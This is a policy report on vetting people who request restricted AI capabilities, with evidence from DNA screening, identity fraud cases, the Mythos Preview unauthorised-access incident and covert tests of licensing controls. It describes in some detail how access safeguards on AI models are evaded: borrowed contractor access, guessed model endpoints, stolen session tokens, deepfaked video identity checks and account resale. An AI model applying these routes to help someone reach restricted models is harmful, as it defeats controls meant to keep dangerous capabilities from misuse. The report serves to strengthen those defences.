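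An institution would also be accountable for the people it vouches for. If it repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble, or failed to deal with misconduct, every researcher there could lose access, and hosts could share the names of those they had excluded. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a precedent. The government decides which agents to regulate and who is legally barred from them, while registered laboratories appoint responsible officials and control access day to day.

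The main advantage of having institutions vet applicants is that they know things about their own researchers that an outside reviewer couldn't easily learn, such as whether somebody came to work last week. Feldman and colleagues also expect little extra burden, since researchers already seek institutional approval for laboratory work and grants. But nobody has yet shown how well institutions would vet applicants for AI access, and the proposal is hardest to apply to two kinds of institution.

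The first institution is careless. It has a real biosafety committee and honest staff, but an administrator signs every request to avoid arguments with colleagues, and doing so has no immediate consequences. The threat of losing access would discourage this only if hosts often discovered misuse and traced it back to the institution. Feldman and colleagues admit that slow, careful misuse by a genuine employee is hard to detect. A careless institution could therefore stay on the trusted list for years because nobody had discovered its mistakes.

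A complicit institution is even harder to detect because it can pass every check described so far. Its letter is genuine, and its director will confirm it from the registered address. Independent confirmation only protects against people who falsely claim to speak for an institution. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, but reply that banks have found ways to detect actors hidden behind complicated ownership. The equivalent here would be to check who owns and funds the institution, how long it has worked in the field, and which established laboratories have collaborated with it. A host would need to do this before accepting any endorsement, and again whenever the institution's ownership changed.

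Vouching could also exclude honest people at small institutions. The researcher's institute may have no biosafety committee and no history with the host. Feldman and colleagues allow a trusted institution to sponsor outsiders such as collaborators and independent researchers. The sponsor would vet the person and the project, oversee the work and risk its own standing. A university that worked with her on the diagnostic test might agree to sponsor her.

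They add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That inference is weak, because a university may refuse when its lawyers dislike the liability or nobody has time for the oversight. The reviewer should find out the reason before counting a refusal against the applicant.

### Comparing the purpose with the evidence

The reviewer judges purpose by comparing the project description with whatever else he can find out. He can make four such comparisons for the researcher's livestock virus test.

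**Publications.** He should check whether she, or anyone at the institute, has published on this virus, on related ones or on diagnostics. Researchers often share names, so he should match the papers to her employer and field, or to her ORCID record, an online profile with a unique identifier for each researcher. A junior scientist may have published nothing, in which case her supervisor's work is a better guide. An impostor using a real scientist's name can also claim her publications, so this check is reliable only if the earlier identity check was.

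**Facilities.** A test has to be tried on samples. If the institute has no laboratory equipped to handle them, the applicant should be able to name a partner that has one, and the reviewer can contact that partner directly. For a purely computational project, the lack of a laboratory is little reason for doubt.

**Biosafety approval.** The reviewer should ask the biosafety committee directly whether the approval is current and what it covers. Approval to handle samples of a virus does not cover altering the virus. A missing approval matters only if the described work would normally require one.

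The reviewer can compare the capability requested with the applicant's stated purpose. An applicant who says she is developing a diagnostic test for a virus has a reason to look for parts of its genome that vary little between strains, because the test has to recognise the virus. She has no obvious reason to want a function that redesigns the virus's surface proteins. This comparison is particularly useful because it needs no reply from anyone, but the reviewer needs to know enough biology, or have an expert to call on, to see the mismatch. He should then ask her about it, since she may have just ticked every box on the form.

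Agreement on all four points makes an honest project likely, but it does less to rule out a careful impostor, who would choose a project to fit the record. After approval, the host can still compare the project description with what the user does.

### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The closest thing to a published procedure for such decisions is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security non-profit. It starts with the tool's risk and derives the checks from that. The framework is based on expert judgement, gathered through six interviews with developers and funders of biological tools and databases, a further 15 interviews and a workshop. Carter and Butchello call its guidance a starting point.

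A developer first assesses how much the tool could help someone misuse biology, for example by predicting which changes would make a pathogen more virulent. Three other factors can raise the risk level: training or validation on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many kinds of organism. The risk level then determines who may have access to the tool. Requirements are stricter for people who receive the full model (its code, data and trained weights) than for those who use it through an API, which keeps the model on the host's computers. The host can monitor API use but cannot supervise or recall a downloaded model.

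| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
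| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

The checks accumulate from one group of users to the next:

- For an **identifiable, legitimate user**, the host runs an automated check of an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. It can rely on an institutional address, membership of the group or a reasonable explanation. If it does not know the institution, it looks for a website or other public information.
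- For a user **with a reason for access**, it also establishes identity more firmly, by a phone or video call or a government ID. It looks for a link to the scientific community in publications, an ORCID record, conferences or the mission of the user's company. A reasonable explanation can serve if these give no assurance. The user should also complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
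- For a user **with a specific project**, it also checks the plans against grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, and the word of another person at the institution who knows about the project.

How much the researcher's unanswered letter matters depends on the level of access. For a level 3 tool behind an API, she could probably qualify despite her director's silence if she had a working email address, some public sign of the institute and a sensible account of her position. If she asked to download a level 4 model, the host would want evidence of the project itself, preferably including confirmation from a colleague, so the director's silence could be a serious obstacle.

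The framework lets a lenient host approve someone on very little evidence. The applicant supplies the "reasonable explanation", and a video call shows that a person exists but not that the name is theirs. Carter and Butchello also do not specify where the host should find contact details for the colleague it calls. A host that adopts the framework should require these details to come from outside the application, and should not approve access to a level 4 tool on an explanation alone.

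Carter and Butchello are lenient on purpose. They warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check. Applicants who are reluctant to identify themselves are not necessarily hiding something. Another interviewee pointed out that some scientists hesitate because they fear their research interests could cost them funding or expose them to intimidation.

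The work of checking is a further difficulty. A level 2 check can be a simple registration form, but even that may be hard to keep up at an academic laboratory with high staff turnover. Levels 3 and 4 need people who can judge individuals and projects. Carter and Butchello would like shared platforms to do this for many developers, and note that the operators of a platform built around a common funder or collaboration would already know many of its users.

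### Customer checks for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have screened customers for longer than AI companies have vetted applicants for restricted models, and Carter and Butchello modelled their checks partly on this practice. DNA providers commonly look for an institutional affiliation when the sequence ordered is harmless. When it resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for a signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks go beyond what NTI recommends for AI tools, even at level 4. The difference is partly justified because DNA companies ship physical material, while AI tools supply only designs.

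DNA synthesis companies usually decide how closely to check a customer based on what the customer orders. Gammack, writing from inside a DNA company, describes this procedure in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Many firms follow a common protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system, because compliance is voluntary and a company that skips the checks may win the order.

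The US government first attached conditions to its research money. Its April 2024 framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from providers that followed the rules. According to a summary by Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security (2025), those providers had to verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered sequences of concern, keep records and report orders that might be illegitimate. They also attested to their own compliance.

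On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification and test suppliers, so compliance will no longer depend on self-attestation. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

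These rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. When NTI published its summary on 12 November, NIST still had to write the verification standards. Suppliers therefore know that they must verify customers, but do not yet have the final federal test of whether they have done so properly. The rules also do not cover buyers without federal money. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements to sell in the United States.

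AI companies could adopt the practice of checking with an institution's biosafety officer. An officer who signs for a particular order confirms the institution, the person and the project together, which an employer's letter rarely does. However, 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports a warning by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the new US policy on synthetic DNA will greatly increase biosafety officers' workload. If he is right, honest institutions may also take longer to answer AI companies, and reviewers should treat a missing reply as weaker evidence against an applicant.

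### When to stop checking

None of these proposals specifies when a reviewer should stop trying to verify a claim. Feldman and colleagues leave review times to whoever adopts their scheme, and Carter and Butchello rely on due diligence and good-faith judgement. Without a stopping point, an honest applicant can wait for months, or a tired reviewer can accept a claim because the file has grown long.

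A workable rule is to stop, and record the claim as unverifiable, when three conditions hold:

1. The reviewer has tried at least two independent channels, and either could have shown the claim to be false as well as true.
2. The applicant has had a chance to suggest another route, such as a funder or a collaborator at a known institution, and the reviewer has followed it up using contact details he found himself.
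3. A deadline has passed that the approving body set, and told the applicant about, at the start.

Each body must judge how many channels to require and how long to make the deadline, and it can reasonably increase both for a more dangerous capability. Further documents from the applicant do not count as channels. The reviewer should stop earlier if no remaining check could change the decision, for example because the applicant is on an exclusion list that the body applies without exception. If the issuer contradicts the claim or disowns the document, the reviewer records that instead.

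Under this rule, the reviewer cannot yet classify the researcher's affiliation as unverifiable, because after two weeks he has tried only one channel. He should call the institute on a number from an independent source, ask her project's funder whether it knows her, and invite her to name a collaborator. If nobody has confirmed or ruled out her affiliation by the deadline, he records her identity as confirmed and her affiliation as unverifiable, with the date of each attempt and the source of each address and number.

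## How forged documents and misused genuine credentials get through

The wrong people can get access to restricted capabilities even when reviewers follow a good procedure. This can happen in at least five ways, each of which gets past a different check.

| Failure | What the approving body sees | Check it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or invented document | A real document with changed details, or one that its named issuer never produced | Looking for signs of forgery |
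| Synthetic identity | A person who does not exist, with a made-up name, face and history | Comparing the applicant's details with one another |
| Stolen identity | A real person's details, presented by someone else | Confirming that the details are correct |
| Front organisation | A registered organisation that hides its real purpose or owner | Asking the issuer for confirmation |
| Shared or sold access | A genuine applicant whose claims are true | Every check made before approval |

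An approving body that accepts a false document, a false identity or a front has made a false approval. If the body judged the applicant correctly but the applicant then shared or sold access, the failure is diversion. One application can involve several of these failures.

Few published cases involve applications for restricted AI capabilities. Much of the evidence comes from banking, immigration and electronic signatures, where impostors face similar checks. The Spanish cases below are police allegations, not court findings.

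### Altered and invented documents

An altered document can be hard to spot because most of it is real. Police in Orihuela, in south-east Spain, arrested 60 people over suspected forgeries of this kind, according to The Leader's *Sixty Arrested in Orihuela in Fake Residency Crackdown* (2026). Police say the suspects changed the dates on genuine receipts for asylum applications so that the holders appeared to have reached the stage at which they could legally work. In other cases, the suspects allegedly replaced the photograph so that one person could use the papers of someone who had gone home.

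If an employer had asked the immigration office only whether such a receipt existed, the office would have confirmed that it did. The employer would have needed to ask for the date to catch the change. A biosafety approval poses the same problem if someone has extended its expiry date or added a virus to the ones it covers, because the committee did issue the original approval.

AI has made it easier to forge documents from scratch. In Kumari's *How generative AI is weakening digital trust in financial services sector*, Jayant Dave of Check Point, a security company that sells protection against such fraud, describes an online seller who admitted supplying more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents. Dave says these let buyers pass customer checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The figure counts sales, so we don't know how many of the documents worked or how many a careful check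 would have caught.

A passport has a standard design and security features that a reviewer can compare with a reference. An employer's letter usually has neither, so a reviewer can learn little by studying it. Asking the named issuer to confirm a document works against both well-made and clumsy forgeries. It is the most important check for forged licences, which government testers have also used.

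### Synthetic identities and AI-generated faces

To create a synthetic identity, an impostor invents a person and produces a face, documents and perhaps an online profile to match. The details will agree with one another because one person made them all, so a reviewer should give that agreement little weight. Records that outside organizations made well before the application are better evidence that the person exists.

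The photograph is unlikely to reveal the impostor. Kumari reports Check Point's claim that "trained experts" correctly identified AI-generated faces only 41% of the time and the general public about 30%. The article doesn't name the study behind these figures, but they match the results of Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. In that experiment, "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, correctly labelled 41% of the generated faces, while two groups with ordinary ability labelled 31% and 30% correctly.

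If this is the source, "trained experts" is the wrong description. The super-recognisers qualified by scoring highly on tests of recognising and matching real faces, and the 41% figure comes from those who had no training in spotting generated faces.

The experiment ran online with 63 super-recognisers, 61 paid participants and 62 volunteers from a research database. Everyone saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to label it "real" or "not real". The experiment used 80 photographs of real people and 80 faces from a generator that was state-of-the-art at the time.

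Separate groups of 76 super-recognisers and 70 paid participants took the same test after about five minutes of training. During the training, they looked at generated faces with visible errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then practised on ten faces with feedback. In a second experiment, new participants saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one.

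| Test | Training | Super-recognisers | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face: share of generated faces labelled "not real" | None | 41% | 30–31% |
| One face: share of generated faces labelled "not real" | Five minutes | 64% | 51% |
| Two faces: share of correct choices (guessing gives 50%) | None | 54% | 42% |
| Two faces: share of correct choices (guessing gives 50%) | Five minutes | 64% | 48% |

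The single-face percentages are low partly because untrained participants tended to call faces real. After allowing for this, Gray and colleagues found untrained super-recognisers did no better than chance. People with ordinary ability did worse than chance, which suggests the generated faces looked more real to them than the real ones.

Training helped both groups by a similar amount, but it only brought people with ordinary ability up to the level of guessing. They caught about half of the generated faces and, judging from their average scores, also labelled about half of the real faces as generated. By the same calculation, trained super-recognisers wrongly flagged a little over a third of the real faces. A reviewer who refused applicants on this basis would turn away many honest people.

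These tests used large, clear, still portraits. A reviewer more often sees a small printed photograph or a moving face on a call, so the results may not carry over. The training also depended on visible errors, which newer generators may not make. Participants took the test straight after the training, and the University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* says later research will examine whether the benefit lasts.

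Software may not solve the problem either. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) concludes in its introduction, based on earlier work, that current tools are not accurate enough to separate real content from fake. For now, reviewers have reason to run another check when a face looks artificial, but no reason to skip one because it looks natural.

### A stolen identity on a live video call

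When an impostor uses a real person's identity, registers will confirm the details, but the impostor may also have to look like that person. In August 2026 Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly tried to pass as other people on live video. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he used the identities of more than 30 real citizens in 38 attempts to obtain electronic certificates, which let their holders sign documents digitally.

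On video calls with a company that issues certificates, a man held up a forged national identity card while software altered his face to match its photograph. The card's imitation security features looked right on camera. Then the software lagged, and the company's security staff saw his own face for about a second.

Police have not said how many of the attempts succeeded before that (Help Net Security, *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover*, 2026), so the case does not show how often this kind of attack works or how often the company's checks stop it.

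The glitch was only one of the things that exposed him. Help Net Security reports that the investigation began when the company flagged a string of suspicious requests. Investigators traced communications and payments and found more than 320 phone lines linked to 24 devices, most of them registered under stolen identities. An approving body can look for similar links by comparing applications. Thirty-eight applications that each look plausible may share a device or a means of payment.

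The phone lines also show that a working number proves little about its holder. *Guardia Civil breaks up suspected €150,000 fraud ring in Valencia* (The Leader, 2026) describes another case, in which police inspected a Valencia phone shop suspected of activating lines in other people's names without the required identity checks. An approving body that uses an automated phone check, as Carter and Butchello suggest for lower-risk biological tools, should treat it as a way to reach the user, not as proof of identity.

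If the man had obtained a certificate, his signatures would have passed every cryptographic test. The certificate would have been genuine but issued in someone else's name. A reviewer who relies on signed credentials therefore needs to know how the issuer checks identity before issuing them. If the issuer uses a video call, someone who fools that check may also be able to fool every organisation that trusts the certificate.

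Knowing what the claimed person looks like may not help a reviewer much to spot a fake image. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* supports this, but it studied celebrities and suggests that the image generator would do less well with people who appear less often online. A junior scientist may be harder to imitate than a film star, but a reviewer is also less likely to know the scientist's face.

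Many remote identity checks include a liveness test to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough. It recommends adding injection attack detection, which looks for video that someone has substituted for the camera's feed, and says this could have protected the Spanish company. That is plausible, but the article gives no test results to support it.

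Kumari also repeats Check Point's warning that fabricated video can defeat remote checks, but gives no independently measured failure rate. Gray and colleagues tested how people judge portraits, so their percentages can't be used as a failure rate for remote checks. An approving body that buys an identity check should ask the supplier for results from an independent laboratory that show how many attacks got through, which kinds the laboratory tried, and how many genuine users the product rejected.

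### Front organisations

A front organization is a complicit institution of the kind described earlier. Its papers are authentic, and its director will reply from the registered address to confirm a false claim.

People set up such organisations for ordinary crimes. The Leader reports that police in the Valencia case suspect the group's leader of registering five fictitious businesses on payment platforms to make stolen money look like sales. *A criminal organization dedicated to tax fraud* (2026), from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, describes another case, in which police and customs officers arrested ten people suspected of supplying fictitious employment contracts to help foreigners obtain residence and work permits. An employer willing to issue a false contract will probably also confirm that the employee is real when an official calls to verify it.

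Some of the companies in the Orihuela case may have played a similar part. Police arrested one administrator because they suspected he knew of irregularities in his workers' papers, and accused another of falsifying documents himself. But they also identified a company that may have been a victim, after several employees submitted papers that appeared altered. A false document from an applicant therefore does not by itself show that the employer is a front.

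Suppose a company registered last year asks for access to test the security of power grids. Besides checking who owns and funds it, the reviewer could contact one of its clients, using contact details found outside the application. A front company may have directors, an office and a good website, but it would have a harder time producing a grid operator that confirms having hired it.

Honest start-ups may also have no clients yet, so reviewers who require several years of history will exclude more front companies but also every honest start-up.

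### Approved users who let others in

Diversion can begin long after an honest application. In the Valencia case, police say the group paid people for the use of their bank accounts and threatened some who tried to stop. The investigation started when a man reported that he had let an acquaintance use his account as a favour. His bank froze the account after detecting money from illicit sources.

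Banks can verify customers correctly when they open their accounts and still end up serving criminals. An AI company faces the same problem if a security tester lends a login to a friend or someone threatens an approved researcher. The background checks that Anthropic requires for its upper tiers might reveal an applicant's criminal record, but they can't show whether the applicant will later let someone else use their access, so the company has to detect the change in use after approval.

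Access can also be stolen from users who never chose to share it. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026), from the security company Okta, describes one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The collection contained thousands of valid session tokens, the codes that keep a user signed in, for technology and AI companies. Okta sells products that protect against this kind of theft, and its figures cover only this collection, not the whole market.

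Someone who steals a session token can enter an account without signing in, so multi-factor authentication does not stop them. The hardware keys that OpenAI requires protect the sign-in, but not necessarily a session already open. Anthropic reduces a related risk by limiting API keys to seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Kirk also recommends restricting keys to known network addresses so that they don't work from anywhere else.

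### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted AI model began with a contractor. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations including large technology companies, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations received access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

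Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating. The table separates the two accounts.

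| | What Bloomberg reported | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders used the model | They did, and they still had access | It was investigating a report of unauthorised access |
| When | From 7 April, and regularly afterwards | Not addressed |
| How | Through a contractor employee's access and an educated guess about where the model was online | The report concerned one of its outside vendors' environments |
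| What they did with it | Nothing related to cybersecurity, according to the source | Not addressed |
| How far it went | The source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased models | No sign that it went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems |

Anthropic's statement, which CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* also includes, confirms that the company was investigating and where it was looking. The statement doesn't establish whether the outsiders used the model, how they reached it, or whether anyone cut off their access.

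The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access at the time. The account of its methods and motives is weaker evidence because it came from the source, who was apparently also the contractor's employee. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group used access "the person had" through work. Someone in that position has a reason to describe the group as harmless. SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, which is a less reassuring motive than curiosity.

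If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter vetting of Glasswing's member companies would have made no difference, because the outsiders used somebody else's access rather than applying to the programme or forging anything. That person had access for work on other Anthropic models or for evaluations, and it is unclear whether this included permission to use Mythos. If it did not, the vendor's environment also failed to separate the restricted model from the rest, since knowing or guessing a model's address should not have been enough to open it.

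The number of people behind each approval adds to the risk. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the participating companies and that a leak was nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). His figure is an estimate, but a company that counts about 50 approved organisations may be trusting many more people than that, including contractors who are not listed on any application.

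In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Parameter (2026), a news site, reported that Anthropic explained it could not check a user's nationality during individual API sessions. A company can know who holds an account without knowing who is using it.

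Parameter also relays a Semafor report that the order stemmed partly from intelligence about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. That claim is second-hand and unconfirmed, and there is no good reason to assume it refers to the forum in Bloomberg's story.

### Resale of AI accounts

There is much more evidence of people reselling ordinary AI accounts. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes a large grey market that gives Chinese developers access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in mainland China. Middlemen route customers' requests through accounts elsewhere. Qian reports that the buyers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as technology workers, and that most want a good model for everyday work.

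Some resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to one occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building, six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar products.

IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* describes resellers who pool genuine subscriptions and divide the unused capacity among dozens of customers. It draws partly on an online discussion in which participants disputed some of the claims. Okta found resellers using fraudulent sign-ups to collect free credits, and one such service had nearly 900 active users.

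Identity checks have made this trade harder but have not ended it. Qian argues that every new control, including live biometric checks, has led to a matching workaround. Some of these workarounds use the faces and documents of ordinary people, many of them already disadvantaged. The check may then work as designed, because a real person presents a real document, but somebody else uses the account afterwards.

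None of this research shows anyone reselling an account with special approval for restricted cybersecurity or biology capabilities. The nearest parallel is in finance, where the security vendor Check Point says criminals trade bank and cryptocurrency accounts that have already passed identity checks. An approved AI account might attract buyers in the same way, because it would let them skip the application.

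The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such sales do not happen, since the companies involved may not detect them or may keep them private. Such sales may be less common because a specially approved user has given a name and often an employer, and could lose both access and reputation if the company traced the sale. But the user might also get a higher price, and the buyer would more likely want the restricted capability than cheap help with coding.

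### What closer document inspection can stop

Closer inspection helps most against altered and invented documents. A trained examiner or better software will catch some forgeries that an ordinary reviewer misses, particularly of passports and other documents with security features. In the Murcia case, an examiner holding the physical card would have had a far better chance of catching the forgery than staff who saw it through a webcam. Inspection helps less with letters and certificates, because even a perfect result shows only that the document has no visible mistakes.

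Inspecting documents can expose a synthetic identity only if the impostor's documents are flawed. It can expose a stolen identity if the thief forged or altered the document, but not if the thief presents a genuine one.

Closer inspection of documents cannot stop a front organisation with authentic papers or a properly approved user who passes access to others. Detecting a front requires checks on the organisation's owners and clients. Limits on devices, user numbers and how long access keys last can make it harder to pass access on, and they have to cover contractors as well as the people named in the application.

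A body that can fund only one improvement to its document checks should usually give reviewers more time to contact issuers rather than buy better forgery detection. Contacting an issuer takes longer than scanning a document, and some of the delay will fall on honest applicants whose institutions are slow to reply.

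## What covert tests of approval systems have found

An approving body seldom learns which of the people it approved had lied, so it can't tell from its own records how well its checks work. Covert tests give more direct evidence, because authorised testers apply for approval or order goods under false claims and see whether anyone stops them. The closest published tests concern radioactive materials and synthetic DNA. None of the tests described here involved an AI access programme, so they are only indirect evidence of how one would perform.

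### Three tests of radioactive-materials controls

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on tests of radioactive-materials controls in 2007, 2016 and 2022. Hospitals and industrial companies use these materials to treat cancer or find flaws in metal welds, but a terrorist could spread them with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users, except in "agreement states", which issue licences themselves. Sellers must verify that a buyer's licence covers the order. GAO tried both deceiving regulators into issuing a licence and deceiving sellers with a forged one.

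An international system sorts quantities of radioactive material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it, and category 2 starts at ten times that amount.

| Report | False claim | Attempts | Who approved or sold | What stopped an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A company that existed only on paper needed radioactive material | Two fake companies | The NRC issued one licence; sellers then accepted an altered copy | Nothing stopped the company that got the licence |
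| 2016 | Companies with empty premises were real businesses | Three licence applications | One state issued a licence; two sellers then accepted orders on an altered copy | Officials' scrutiny during site visits, in two cases |
| 2022 | Shell companies held licences, which GAO had forged | Three orders | Two US sellers shipped material | A foreign seller contacted the state named on the licence |

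In the 2007 test, investigators set up two fake companies and obtained a genuine licence for a category 4 quantity of radioactive material, according to Woodward (2017) in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC’s Materials Licensing Program*. GAO's *Nuclear Security* shows that this took little effort. The investigators travelled to another state to send and collect mail, and they obtained training as a radiation safety officer. Otherwise they worked from their office in Washington, using information from the NRC's website. They then altered the licence to make it appear to allow unlimited purchases, and sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity.

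The NRC responded with new screening criteria and told officials to visit unfamiliar applicants before licensing them. It also built an online system where sellers can verify licences for category 1 and 2 quantities. It kept paper licences because it judged in 2008 that replacing about 20,000 of them would be impractical and too expensive.

For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators leased vacant space for three fictitious companies and did not make it look like a working business. Each company applied for a quantity just below category 2. Officials visited two of the companies and asked enough questions that neither got a licence. In the third case, a state official accepted the company's assurances that it would build its facilities, hire qualified staff and construct secure storage after it received the licence (Exchange Monitor, *GAO Uncovers Lax NRC Security Measures*).

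The investigators again altered the licence and placed orders with two sellers. White (2016), writing for the NRC, acknowledged that GAO could have received twice the authorised quantity, enough to require additional security.

The NRC learned of the test in October 2015. It wrote to the agreement states, ran training on pre-licensing visits, and began examining the weaknesses through working groups. Guidance issued in 2019 requires an in-person visit to every unknown applicant and includes questions about security. GAO considers that this guidance implements one of its recommendations. GAO had also asked the NRC to make sellers of category 3 material confirm each licence with the regulator, but the NRC did not.

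According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO investigators in the 2022 test set up five shell companies with websites in four states and made counterfeit licences from images they found online. They rented no premises, and because they never applied for a licence, the improved site visits could not catch them.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a covert test in which two US sellers accepted copies of a forged licence and each shipped a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. Several such purchases could have added up to a category 2 quantity. A third seller, based abroad, contacted the state to verify the licence, and the state recognised the forgery and told the FBI. US rules did not require the seller to check, and GAO notes that checking was against the seller's financial interest.

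Three orders are too few to measure how often sellers fail, but the outcomes differed because the two US sellers relied on a copy of the licence, while the foreign seller checked with the supposed issuer.

### Why a copy of the licence is still enough

The rule that let the two US sellers rely on a copy was still in force in July 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of byproduct material*, a seller may read a current copy of the buyer's licence or accept the buyer's written statement that it has one. A seller may also confirm the licence with the issuer if it can't readily use the other methods or wants to check what it has received.

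Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities must follow a stricter rule and verify the licence with the regulator or through the online system, because a paper copy does not suffice. The NRC counts about 11,000 such transfers a year, so issuer confirmation is workable on a fairly large scale. The NRC says GAO left these categories out of its 2022 test because it agreed that the controls were effective. GAO's report says only that GAO did not test them because sellers would have had to verify the licence. The stricter check is probably much better, but the 2022 test did not measure how well it works.

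NRC staff proposed extending verification to category 3 in December 2022. The commissioners split two to two, and NRC ended the effort in *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024). According to GAO, the agency had taken no further action on the recommendation by March 2026. It had also postponed testing QR codes and other security features for licences, which it expected to finish in early 2027.

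GAO and the NRC disagree partly about how much harm category 3 material could do. When setting security requirements, the NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. GAO also counts the effects of evacuation and contamination, which it expects could kill hundreds of people and cost billions of dollars. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. A covert test can show that a check fails, but the approving body still has to decide whether the possible harm justifies a better one.

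More recent proposals would mostly loosen the rules. In May the NRC (2026) proposed that some users, including those with portable gauges, could register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the requirements instead of applying for a specific licence. An executive order requires final rules by 23 November 2026. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) would relax several security requirements for categories 1 and 2, but its listed changes do not include licence verification.

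### The 1918 influenza orders

In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had tested 38 DNA companies by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from them, with FBI approval. Thirty-six companies shipped DNA, and together they supplied enough to make the virus three times over.

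The buyer had no background in influenza research, gave a false name and pretended to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that the delivery address was an office. The companies that shipped included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. One company asked for proof of biosafety approval.

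The test combined a false customer with orders that the team had disguised, so the 95% failure rate cannot be attributed to customer checks alone. Whether a company checks a customer usually depends on the sequence ordered, so a company that missed the disguise may never have looked into the customer. The 36 shipments show that the whole process failed, but not how many companies examined the false affiliation and believed it.

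The test still exposed a weakness in how companies check customers. A brief check of every new customer, requiring no forensic skill, could have shown that the stated employer did no laboratory work, even when the sequence seemed harmless. It would also have flagged some honest people, such as the founder of a new company who works from an office, so the sensible response would have been to ask for an explanation.

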